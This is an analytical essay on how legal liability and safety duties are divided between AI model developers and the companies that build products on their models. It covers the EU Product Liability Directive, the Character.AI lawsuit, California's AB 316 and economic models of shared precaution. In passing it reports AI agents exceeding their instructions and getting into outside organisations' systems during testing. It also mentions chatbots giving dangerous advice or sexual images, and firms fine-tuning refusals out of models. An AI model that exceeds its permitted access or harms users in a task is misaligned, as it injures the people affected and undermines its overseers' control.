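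Member states must turn the Directive into national law by 9 December. Less than four months before that deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to the Austrian blog post *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). At least four countries have therefore adopted the rules, and probably a few more, since Slovakia and the Netherlands were also expected to do so in the autumn.

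In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a company. Judges must interpret the old national law in line with the Directive as far as the wording allows, and the person may be able to claim damages from the state. The rules will also differ slightly between countries that meet the deadline. Finland will keep manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered, and Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold for the easier rules on proof.

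### Whom an injured user can sue

Suppose a small company in Lyon launches a household-advice app in January 2027. The app runs on a Californian developer's model through a cloud API. A woman in Hamburg asks how to remove limescale from her kettle, and the app tells her to mix an acidic descaler with bleach. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which injures her lungs. Her medical costs and lost wages come to €40,000.

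| Company | Can she sue it? | Its most likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| App maker | Yes, even if only the model was defective | The app was as safe as the public could expect |
| Model developer | Yes, if the model was defective and made the app defective | The app's design, or the app maker's instructions to the developer, caused the defect |
| Developer's authorised representative in the EU | Yes, because the developer is outside the EU | The same as the developer's |
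| Shop that offers the app under its own name | Yes, as a manufacturer | The same as the app maker's |
| App store | Only if it looks like the supplier and cannot name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month | It named one |

The shop appears in the table because anyone who puts their own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, while a deployer that only uses a chatbot in its work does not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand.

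The developer's defence depends on what the app maker did. If the app maker's standing instructions told the model always to answer directly and never to refuse, or if the app maker switched off a filter that would have caught the answer, the developer has a good argument that the defect lay in the app. That argument fails if the app maker changed nothing and the model recommends the mixture to anyone who asks. Most real cases will probably fall between these two.

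A business that stores and posts a toy for a foreign seller is also liable if the maker has no importer or representative in the EU. But a parent who orders a bear directly from a workshop in China may find nobody in Europe to sue.

### Is bad advice a defective product?

The companies' best argument is that an answer is information, and the Directive does not treat information as a product. The EU Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old rules in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice did not affect whether the printed paper itself was safe.

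A court may treat an app differently from a newspaper. Software is a product under the Directive partly because it can cause damage "through its execution", and the app composed its answer by running. The woman in Hamburg can also base her claim on the app's design, such as the lack of a check for dangerous mixtures, without arguing that a sentence can be defective. Her case would be stronger still against an app whose whole purpose is to prevent harm, such as one that checks medicine doses, because courts must consider a failure to fulfil that purpose.

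A court could accept this without making companies liable for every false sentence, since it would still have to decide how safe the public may expect a household app to be. No model gives perfect answers, but it seems people can expect the maker of an app for cleaning questions to have tested it on well-known hazards. Until the Court of Justice rules on a chatbot, companies will have a reasonable argument on this point, especially where the product is a general assistant.

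### Easier proof

The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. This is hard when the evidence sits on a company's servers, so the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once she has shown that her claim is plausible. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A product that lacks legally required logging counts as breaking such a safety rule.

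The most useful provision for AI cases applies when a case is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure. If the claimant shows that a defect, or its link with the damage, is likely, the court presumes it. She doesn't have to explain how the model works or why its workings make the case hard to prove. The company can rebut the presumption.

A defendant must disclose only the evidence at its own disposal, and the Directive leaves evidence held by third parties to national law. The app maker in Lyon may have the conversation but not the model's test results or the developer's server logs. The claimant therefore has good reason to sue both companies, even if the app maker could easily pay the full damages.

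Courts may treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Lawmakers wrote that rule with physical goods in mind, but a lawyer could try to extend it to a model that runs in many apps, so a judgment against one app might also help people hurt by another.

### What contracts can and cannot move

Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the woman in Hamburg can collect the full €40,000 from either the app maker or the model developer. Whoever pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. If she collects from the app maker and a court finds that the developer should bear 70% of the loss, the app maker could recover €28,000. But if the developer's terms validly cap its liability at the fees paid in the previous year, say €3,000, the app maker recovers only that amount and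 bears the other €37,000.

The cap doesn't affect the injured user, because no contract, including the app's own terms of use, can limit or exclude a company's liability to her. If the app maker goes bankrupt, she can collect everything from the developer. The developer may have a clause that makes the app maker repay it, but that is worth little against a bankrupt firm. A well-drafted contract can therefore leave a small app maker with almost all of the cost for as long as it can pay, and the larger developer takes over when it can't. This works for the injured user, but it gives the developer less reason to make the model safer if most of its customers stay solvent.

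Large developers may not be able to shift the whole cost of liability to integrators. The Directive expressly lets an integrator waive its claim against a software supplier that is a micro or small enterprise. Lawmakers wanted to protect small software firms that supply big manufacturers, but in AI the supplier is usually the larger company. An integrator could argue that this permission would be pointless if every supplier could obtain the same waiver. A developer would reply that the Directive otherwise leaves claims between companies to national law. Until courts decide, an integrator with any bargaining power should ask for a higher cap on claims for personal injury.

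Contracts bind customers more strongly when the loss is purely financial. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent, and the Directive does not cover those losses. Because customers have agreed to the terms, their remaining protection comes from banking and consumer law. A bystander is in a better position on this point because they have not signed a contract.

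Insurance is the other way to shift the cost. A small integrator can insure against claims it could not pay, and a developer can require its customers to carry this insurance. Some cloud providers similarly indemnify customers against copyright claims.

### Altered and open models

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as its manufacturer. They have the same defences as any manufacturer, and can also avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part their modification did not affect. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that was not foreseen in the original manufacturer's risk assessment, and also creates or increases a danger.

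The product liability test considers harm much more directly than the one-third compute test that the Commission uses for model providers. A company that removes a model's refusals with a short training run could become liable as a manufacturer without taking on a provider's duties under the AI Act. The original developer may also stay liable, because its control extends to modifications that it authorises. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service has arguably authorised the result. It is unclear whether an open licence that permits changes also counts as authorisation, since lawmakers specified only that a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it.

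The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university group publishes a model and the company in Lyon builds its app on it, the woman in Hamburg can sue only the company, which is liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the app. If the company is bankrupt, she may get nothing. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases but don't have to.

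Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data for anything beyond security, compatibility or interoperability. Giving a model away to attract customers to paid services is harder to classify. Goods that a business supplies for free can still count as commercial, and Januschewsky doubts that the exclusion would protect a free tool on a firm's website. Meta's Llama models would probably fall outside the exclusion anyway, because their licence doesn't let everyone use them.

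### The case against Character.AI and Google

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the closest American courts have come to deciding whether a model is a component. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company, and in 2024 Google rehired them and paid for a licence to the company's technology.

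Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and helped integrate its models into it. Google replied that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not designed or managed any part of the app. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including the claim against Google as a component maker. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The EU draws a similar line between software and information. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

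At this stage the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so nobody had yet shown that Google supplied a component or that it was defective. This case will not resolve either question, because the parties told the court in January 2026 that they, along with families in several other states, had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms.

The Garcia ruling still gives developers reason to take such claims seriously, but it fits an ordinary cloud API poorly. The court described a close relationship, with shared founders, shared technology and alleged participation in the design. A developer whose customer signed up with a credit card has done much less to integrate its model, so a plaintiff would have to prove that the model itself was defective, which is harder.

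### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, enacted in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, prohibits a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would bar Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, as well as a developer's claim that its agent acted on its own initiative.

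AB 316 still lets companies contest causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to somebody else's fault. If the household app had injured someone in Sacramento, the app maker could not defend itself by saying the model acted on its own, but it could blame the company that trained the model. The law limits blame to people and companies, but it does not settle which of them should pay.

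The unforeseeability defence may matter most. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that it should rarely succeed, because published incidents already show that agents exceed their instructions, and the legal test is generally whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened.

### Washington in autumn 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, want AI developers to be financially responsible for the safety of their products. They argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). President Trump has added that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately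 and remedy "any and all harm".

The administration favours making developers pay, but existing law doesn't clearly do so. Legal experts told Eastland that cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak to do this and that few precedents exist. A model's behaviour also depends on the person or company using it. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it is "unsettled" whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

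Settlements make this problem worse. *Garcia* took about 15 months from filing to settlement and produced no finding on who had made what. If other companies also settle their riskiest cases, precedent will develop slowly, and integrators will have to guess at their share of the liability in the meantime.

Some courts have nevertheless applied old law to new suppliers. In 2024 a federal court in California let a job applicant, Derek Mobley, proceed with a discrimination claim against Workday, which makes software that screens candidates, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes the complaint as alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about their safety. These cases support Bessent and Sacks to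 some extent, but neither would establish what the household app's maker could recover from its supplier.

A bipartisan group of senators wants legislation that would impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models for their misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. Covering both groups avoids the weakness of a rule that binds only one, but a workable law would also have to specify how they divide the cost. Criminal liability needs particular care, since an ordinary business that uses an agent can't inspect the model and might be prosecuted for a failure it couldn't predict.

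Strict liability for deployers alone would be simpler. The injured person would always know whom to sue, and the deployer could choose a safer supplier. But *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that businesses may stop using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. That warning also supports the paper's own proposal, a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person. A more modest solution would let the deployer recover from the developer when the fault was in the model, regardless of the standard terms.

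### Europe after the AI Liability Directive

The Commission had also proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Unlike the product rules, it could have covered claims by companies and claims for discrimination or financial loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

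In 2026, AI agents got into outside organisations' systems during testing, which revived the argument. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has repeatedly called the AI Act sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents. In the same interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, names Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among the MEPs who see gaps. They worry that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies run experiments that cause harm.

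Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist groups supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about AI liability. A Green MEP responded to the worry that liability would hold back innovation by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

The comparison fits the woman in Hamburg, but the new product rules already treat her much as they would the charger's owner. The MEPs' concern about testing is better founded. A developer can escape product liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which will often be true of a model still under test. A hospital or software company whose systems the model damages also can't claim, because the rules compensate only natural persons. Virkkunen can point to the Commission's power to fine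 the developer under the AI Act, but a fine wouldn't compensate the hospital or the software company.

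## Which division of duties gives safer defaults

Compensation, fines and court orders come after somebody has been hurt, so they make products safer only if companies expect them and change their defaults in time. The nine cases allow a rough check of which duties have led companies to do this.

### Nine cases side by side

Where no single incident stands behind a set of rules, the table uses the example that best shows how the rules divide the work.

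| Case | Who set the default | Who could change it | Who carried the duty | What triggered a correction | How long it took | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: recruiting tool | System provider | System provider; the employer within limits | Both, but only from December 2027 | Nothing yet | Not known | Nothing yet |
| Grok on X | xAI | xAI | X, under the DSA | Publicity and pressure from regulators, perhaps also from Apple | 16 days to the technical limits on X | Number of sexual images |
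| Google's AI summaries (Munich) | Google | Google | Google, according to the court | Complaints, then a lawsuit | Nearly four months from complaint to court order | Share of summaries with mistakes |
| Advertising tools | Meta and Google | The platform for everyone; the advertiser for its own ads | Advertiser | Advertisers' own checks | Not known | No error rate |
| AI toys | Toy maker, starting from the developer's model | Toy maker and developer; for Kumma, also the owner | Toy maker, under the developer's policy | A consumer group's tests | Kumma was better a year later, Alilo's bunny was not | Share of unsuitable answers |
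| App stores | App maker | App maker; sometimes the model developer | App maker, under the stores' rules | A watchdog's report and press questions | Hours for some removals; similar apps still on sale three months later | Number of apps that could undress women |
| Open-weight models | Developer, then whoever altered the files last | Anyone with the files | Developer before release, integrator afterwards | Users recognised Kimi K2.5 inside Cursor | Days, for a missing credit | Licence conflicts |
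| Labelling laws | App maker and model developer | App maker for pictures, mostly the developer for text | App maker in the EU, developer in California, nearly every link in China | Start of the legal duties | Too early to tell | Share of image generators with adequate marking |
| Product liability: Character.AI | Character Technologies | Character Technologies | Its maker; Google's part was in dispute | A lawsuit, which ended in a settlement | 15 months, without a finding | Nothing |

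In most cases, the responsible company fixed the fault only after outsiders pointed it out. These outsiders were journalists, consumer groups, a defamed publisher and some programmers. Advertisers did find faults in their own ads, but they had a financial reason to look, because an ad showing a bicycle with two handlebars loses the retailer sales.

When a company fixes a bad default before launch, the public never hears of it, so the table mostly contains products whose internal checks had already failed. It therefore doesn't show that companies rarely catch their own mistakes, but it suggests that a formal duty was not enough to make those checks work.

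Owning the whole chain did not guarantee a safe default either. xAI and Google could each have changed their product without asking anyone. X limited Grok's picture editing after 16 days of worldwide attention, whereas the publishers in Munich had to take Google to court. The main difference was probably how much pressure each company was under.

In advertising, platforms set the defaults while another company answers for the results, and the platforms have kept adding automatic changes. The EU's rule on marking text has a similar split between the app maker and the model developer. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule.

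The evidence in the table is not enough to rank the nine arrangements by safety. Nobody has measured the same harm in the same product before and after a duty moved from one company to another, and the available figures measure different things. The labelling laws offer the best chance of a proper comparison because researchers audited image generators before the EU duty began and could now repeat the audit.

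### One filter or a thousand safeguards

No case includes figures for what each safeguard cost and how much harm it prevented, so the figures in this example are invented. A model is embedded in 1,000 products, each with an expected harm of 100. The developer can spend 20,000 on a filter that removes 60% of the harm in every product. Each integrator can spend 15 on a product-level safeguard that halves whatever harm remains.

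| Safeguards | Spending | Remaining harm | Total cost | Total cost if half the integrators strip out the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Filter alone | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Product safeguards alone | 15,000 | 50,000 | 65,000 | 65,000 |
| Both | 35,000 | 20,000 | 55,000 | 70,000 |

When the filter is in place everywhere, the cheapest arrangement is to combine it with the products' own protections. Each safeguard makes the other less valuable, though. The filter prevents 60,000 of harm if the products have no protection of their own, but only 30,000 if they do.

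If half the integrators remove the filter, as an open-weight release allows, product safeguards alone become the cheapest choice. The filter saves more than it costs only if fewer than one in three integrators remove it.

When products also have their own safeguards, the filter saves 30 per product, so it recovers its fixed cost only if the model is in at least 667 products. This favours model-level safeguards for a large developer's popular model and counts against requiring them from a university group with a dozen users.

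The type of harm matters as much as the number of products. In the example, a filter that prevented less than 40% of the harm would not be worth building alongside product safeguards. A general filter would prevent almost none of the harm from misstating a returns period, but it could prevent much of the harm from sexual images of real people.

The arrangement with the lowest total cost is not always the safest. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) defines the social goal as minimizing the sum of precaution costs and expected harm, and gives an example in which moderate care costs society less than high care even though high care prevents more accidents. In the invented example, after half the integrators have removed the filter, harm is 35,000 with both safeguards and 50,000 with product safeguards alone. Having both costs 5,000 more when precautions and harm are added together,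 but anyone who counts a unit of harm as at least a third worse than a unit of spending would still choose both.

Shavell, a Harvard law professor, leaves aside who bears the harm because he assumes that taxes and transfers can correct an unfair distribution. That assumption works tolerably well for lost refunds but badly for a student whose classmates have shared a fake nude picture of her. For harm of that kind, there is good reason to accept the more expensive arrangement.

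### When two parties must take care

Accident law has a standard model for cases in which two parties can each reduce the risk. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) describes an injurer who spends x on care and a victim who spends y. The probability of an accident, p(x, y), falls as either spends more, and an accident causes harm h. The best levels of care minimise x + y + p(x, y)h.

Suppose the injurer is a driver and the victim a cyclist. If the driver must always pay, the cyclist has no financial reason to be careful. If the driver must pay unless the cyclist was careless, the cyclist takes care to avoid bearing the loss. The driver, who then has to pay for any accident, takes care too. If the driver must pay only when the driver was careless, both also take care, because the cyclist bears the loss whenever the driver was careful.

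Shavell notes that picking a single cheapest cost avoider makes sense only if either party could prevent the accident alone by taking one fixed precaution. In the filter example, neither company can do that, and each safeguard prevents more harm than it costs. A court that looked for one responsible company would therefore overlook a worthwhile precaution.

The model is about an injurer and a victim, but its reasoning applies fairly well to two companies. One company could pay for any remaining harm unless the other had failed to take the care expected of it. With an AI toy, for example, the toymaker would pay unless the AI developer had skipped a required safeguard, in which case the developer would pay.

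To set the right standard of care, courts would need to know how each party's actions affect the risk. For a chatbot, the companies themselves often don't know this.

Careful companies may also sell too much. If a toy maker pays only when it has been careless, it can meet the standard of care, sell a million bears and ignore the harm the standard doesn't prevent. Making it pay regardless of fault corrects this, but then a developer that is liable only for carelessness has no reason to limit how many toy makers it supplies. Dari Mattiacci and Parisi, in *The Economics of Tort Law*, emphasise that no liability rule can give every party perfect incentives to take precautions, so lawmakers have to choose among imperfect ones. Shavell advises holding the party whose level of activity matters more liable regardless of fault. For toys that is probably the maker, which decides how many to sell and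 to what age group.

### When the developer can react to a rule

Accident law usually treats the parties as strangers, but a developer and an integrator do business with each other. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a "generalist" and a "specialist", roughly a developer and an integrator, who first agree how to split the revenue. The generalist then invests in improving the technology, and the specialist invests in improving it further for its own field.

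In one illustration, the developer raises performance to 21, the specialist raises it to 25, and the developer gets 80% of the revenue. If revenue is also 25, the developer receives 20 and the specialist 5. Laufer and colleagues call a specialist who improves the technology a contributor, one who sells it without improving it a free-rider, and one who declines to use it an abstainer.

Their later paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, adds safety and a regulator. In its simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the two companies have agreed to split revenue evenly. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50 and each company earns 0.1875.

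Now the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist must supply all the safety or give up the product. The specialist spends 0.2401 and receives 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The developer earns 0.245 without investing. The product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

That loss is tiny, but a weaker rule causes a larger one. With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.38 would reduce it by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as much as it did before the rule. A minimum above 0.50 cannot lower safety, though a very strict one may drive the specialist out. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule for the specialist will lower safety.

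Rules for both companies can do much better. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and a final level of 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. The companies could not have reached this result with a promise alone, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would earn more by adding less than it had agreed to. The rule makes the promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

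*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models one developer and several competing integrators, and finds that a minimum safety level for the integrators never reduces the developer's investment. The paper attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their model's simpler costs and lack of competition between integrators. The order of events may also matter. In the newer model, the developer invests before negotiating its fees, so a less safe AI model earns it less money. Laufer and colleagues instead have the companies agree on how to split revenue before they invest.

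The paper still finds that the developer may invest too little, because the integrators keep part of what they gain from a safer model. In the filter example, suppose the integrators already have their own safeguards and pay for all remaining harm. The filter would then save them 30,000. If the developer can recover only 15,000 of that through higher fees, it won't spend 20,000 to build the filter, even though doing so would save 10,000 overall.

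In this model, the developer also invests more in safety when integrators pay a subscription than when they pay per token, because per-token charges discourage use and reduce the developer's profit. Many cloud APIs charge per token.

### How well the assumptions fit the cases

Both models assume that companies gain financially from safety. Laufer and colleagues let revenue rise with safety, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* makes integrators bear the cost of accidents. Several of the cases do not fit this assumption, because Grok's pictures, toys sold with subscriptions and ads that overstate an offer may all earn more without safeguards. Where the less safe product earns more, a rule is less likely to backfire, because the developer has little voluntary safety investment to withdraw. But companies are also unlikely to make the product safe without a rule.

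Laufer and colleagues also assume that the specialist can only add safety, but a specialist can reduce it when the model's weights are open or its API lets customers loosen the filters. The models also assume strict enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with the case of Alilo's bunny.

A developer with thousands of customers is also unlikely to make its whole model less safe because toy makers face a new rule. It is more likely to skip the extra work that a particular group of customers needs, such as a strict filter for children. Something like this happened when xAI's own app had a safeguard that a customer's app lacked. That case doesn't test the backfiring result, because the customer had not faced a new rule beforehand.

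The EU AI Act may eventually allow a real-world test of how the division of duties affects safety. From December 2027, it will require safety from the makers of high-risk products, but not from most developers of the models inside them. Laufer and colleagues find that a weak rule can backfire under a similar arrangement. Researchers could compare how the same developers' models behave in recruiting tools before and after that date.

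### Regulating the companies that modify models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) compares three ways to deal with companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify someone else's model. Policymakers could place duties on those companies, place duties on the original developer, or rely on liability law and voluntary guidance.

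Rules for companies that modify a model would let a regulator act directly against a dangerous change. Williams and colleagues would ideally apply these rules only to companies that have raised, or are likely to raise, a risk to an unacceptable level, and only where a duty would meaningfully reduce that risk. Such a company might have to register, update the model's documentation, test the modified version and report incidents to the original developer. The reporting duty would fill a gap in the AI Act.

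The main objection to placing compliance duties on firms that modify a model is that there are so many of them. Regulators could not watch them all, small firms would suffer most from the cost, and some would ignore the rules. A firm may also disable a safeguard without realising it, because it knows little about how the developer built the model.

Regulators could instead require the developer to guard against what its customers might do. The developer could vet customers, monitor fine-tuning, forbid changes that use more than a set amount of compute, and leave a margin of safety for likely modifications. Many developers already claim to do some of this. But if regulators can act only against the developer, they have no power over anyone who modifies the model and evades these controls. Developers might also forbid useful changes or store customers' conversations for long periods, and most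 of the controls don't work on open-weight models.

Liability law can deal with risks that existing rules don't cover, but it develops slowly, and an injured person may be unable to prove what either company did. Williams and colleagues recommend issuing voluntary guidance immediately, including in any rules for developers a duty to account for modifications, and adding targeted duties for modifiers if those steps aren't enough.

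That order makes sense for very capable models, which few companies can build but many can alter. It fits the toy and app cases less well. Williams and colleagues exclude companies that use a model unmodified for a specific purpose, and as far as anyone knows most of the toy makers did that. Williams and colleagues also found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce" at the time. In the toy cases, the trouble came largely from how companies built and sold the finished product, and there are stronger reasons to give those companies duties now.

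### Whoever sets the default, or whoever earns the revenue

A simpler rule would put the duty on whoever set the default. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly proposes holding each company liable for the layers it controls. In advertising, Meta would be responsible for a background it added without being asked, and the retailer would be responsible for the price it supplied. The duty would then fall on a company that can correct the default for everyone at once.

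Responsibility for defaults is hard to divide because companies choose them one after another. If a toy maker leaves a developer's settings untouched, both have arguably set the toy's default. A company should be treated as adopting any default it passes on, while the developer should remain responsible for what it recommends to customers who change nothing. A harder problem is that no single company in the chain knows how the whole system works, as Reed and colleagues point out.

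Companies could also try to escape the rule by setting no default and making the user choose. The design of that choice can still steer users, as when a consent banner hides the refuse button, so the rule would have to count the design as a default.

Another proposal would place duties on whoever earns the revenue, in line with the benefit principle that Teichmann describes. A practical advantage is that this company has the money for testing and compensation. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* adds some support. In its model, a wider range of weak rules backfire when they bind only the specialist if the developer's share of the revenue is larger. If the developer takes 80% in the simple version, any minimum from about 0.30 to 0.50 lowers safety. So there is more reason to bind the developer as well when it takes most of the revenue.

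Revenue is a poor guide to who can prevent harm. App stores earn commission on apps whose models they can't inspect, while the developer of a free open-weight model may earn nothing from it. Companies can also shift revenue by contract. In *Fine-Tuning Games*, they bargain over the split, and a specialist can win a better share by threatening to walk away. If duties were assigned by revenue, both companies would have a reason to book it elsewhere. Revenue seems more useful for setting the size of fines or insurance requirements than for assigning duties.

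### Shared duties and the risk of relying on each other

When companies share duties, each may leave the work to the other, as the filter example shows. Suppose the law makes the developer and the integrators each pay for half of all harm. If the developer has already built the filter, a product safeguard would prevent 20 of harm but save the integrator only 10. The safeguard costs 15, so the integrator doesn't add it.

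If the integrators act first, the developer relies on them and doesn't add the filter, because the filter would cost 20,000 and save the developer only 15,000 of the 30,000 in harm it prevents. The total cost is 60,000 or 65,000, depending on who acts first, compared with 55,000 if both safeguards were in place.

The outcome changes if each company has its own task and pays for all the remaining harm if it neglects that task. An integrator without a safeguard would then risk 40 to save 15, and a developer without a filter would risk 50,000 to save 20,000, so each would do its task whatever the other did. The objection is therefore much weaker against separate duties that a regulator can check one by one than against a vague shared responsibility.

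xAI and the app maker that used its model each left the safeguard to the other. California's labelling law, by contrast, gives the developer and the large platforms different duties, so a platform won't be able to excuse a missing notice by saying that the developer should have provided it. Companies would still rely on each other to some extent. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, integrators spend less on safety when the developer spends more, although the combined level doesn't fall.

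Companies need separate tasks even when they share information. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that duties based on the provider's disclosures do not adequately address responsibility scattered among many companies.

Dividing the duties doesn't settle who compensates an injured person. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI. They cite Nevada and Oregon, which generally make each defendant in a negligence case pay only its own share but keep joint liability for some environmental harm. Their results also suggest that jurors would be unlikely to find an innocent deployer careless just to get the victim paid.

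Nguyen and colleagues accept that the rule could slow small companies, but think stronger incentives to invest in safety would justify this. The same rule could cover both developers and integrators, provided that a small integrator could recover the developer's share even if standard contract terms ruled this out. The EU's new product liability rules already cover both for physical injury.

The rules also need a limit on which companies have duties. Schnurr describes AI agents that call on outside services, such as a search engine. The search engine's operator may not know that a recruiting tool is using its results, and the tool's maker may have no realistic way to get a written agreement from the operator. If every such service shared the duties for high-risk products, some might block AI agents altogether. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms for suppliers that could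 distinguish a company that knowingly supplies a recruiting tool from one whose public website the tool happens to read.
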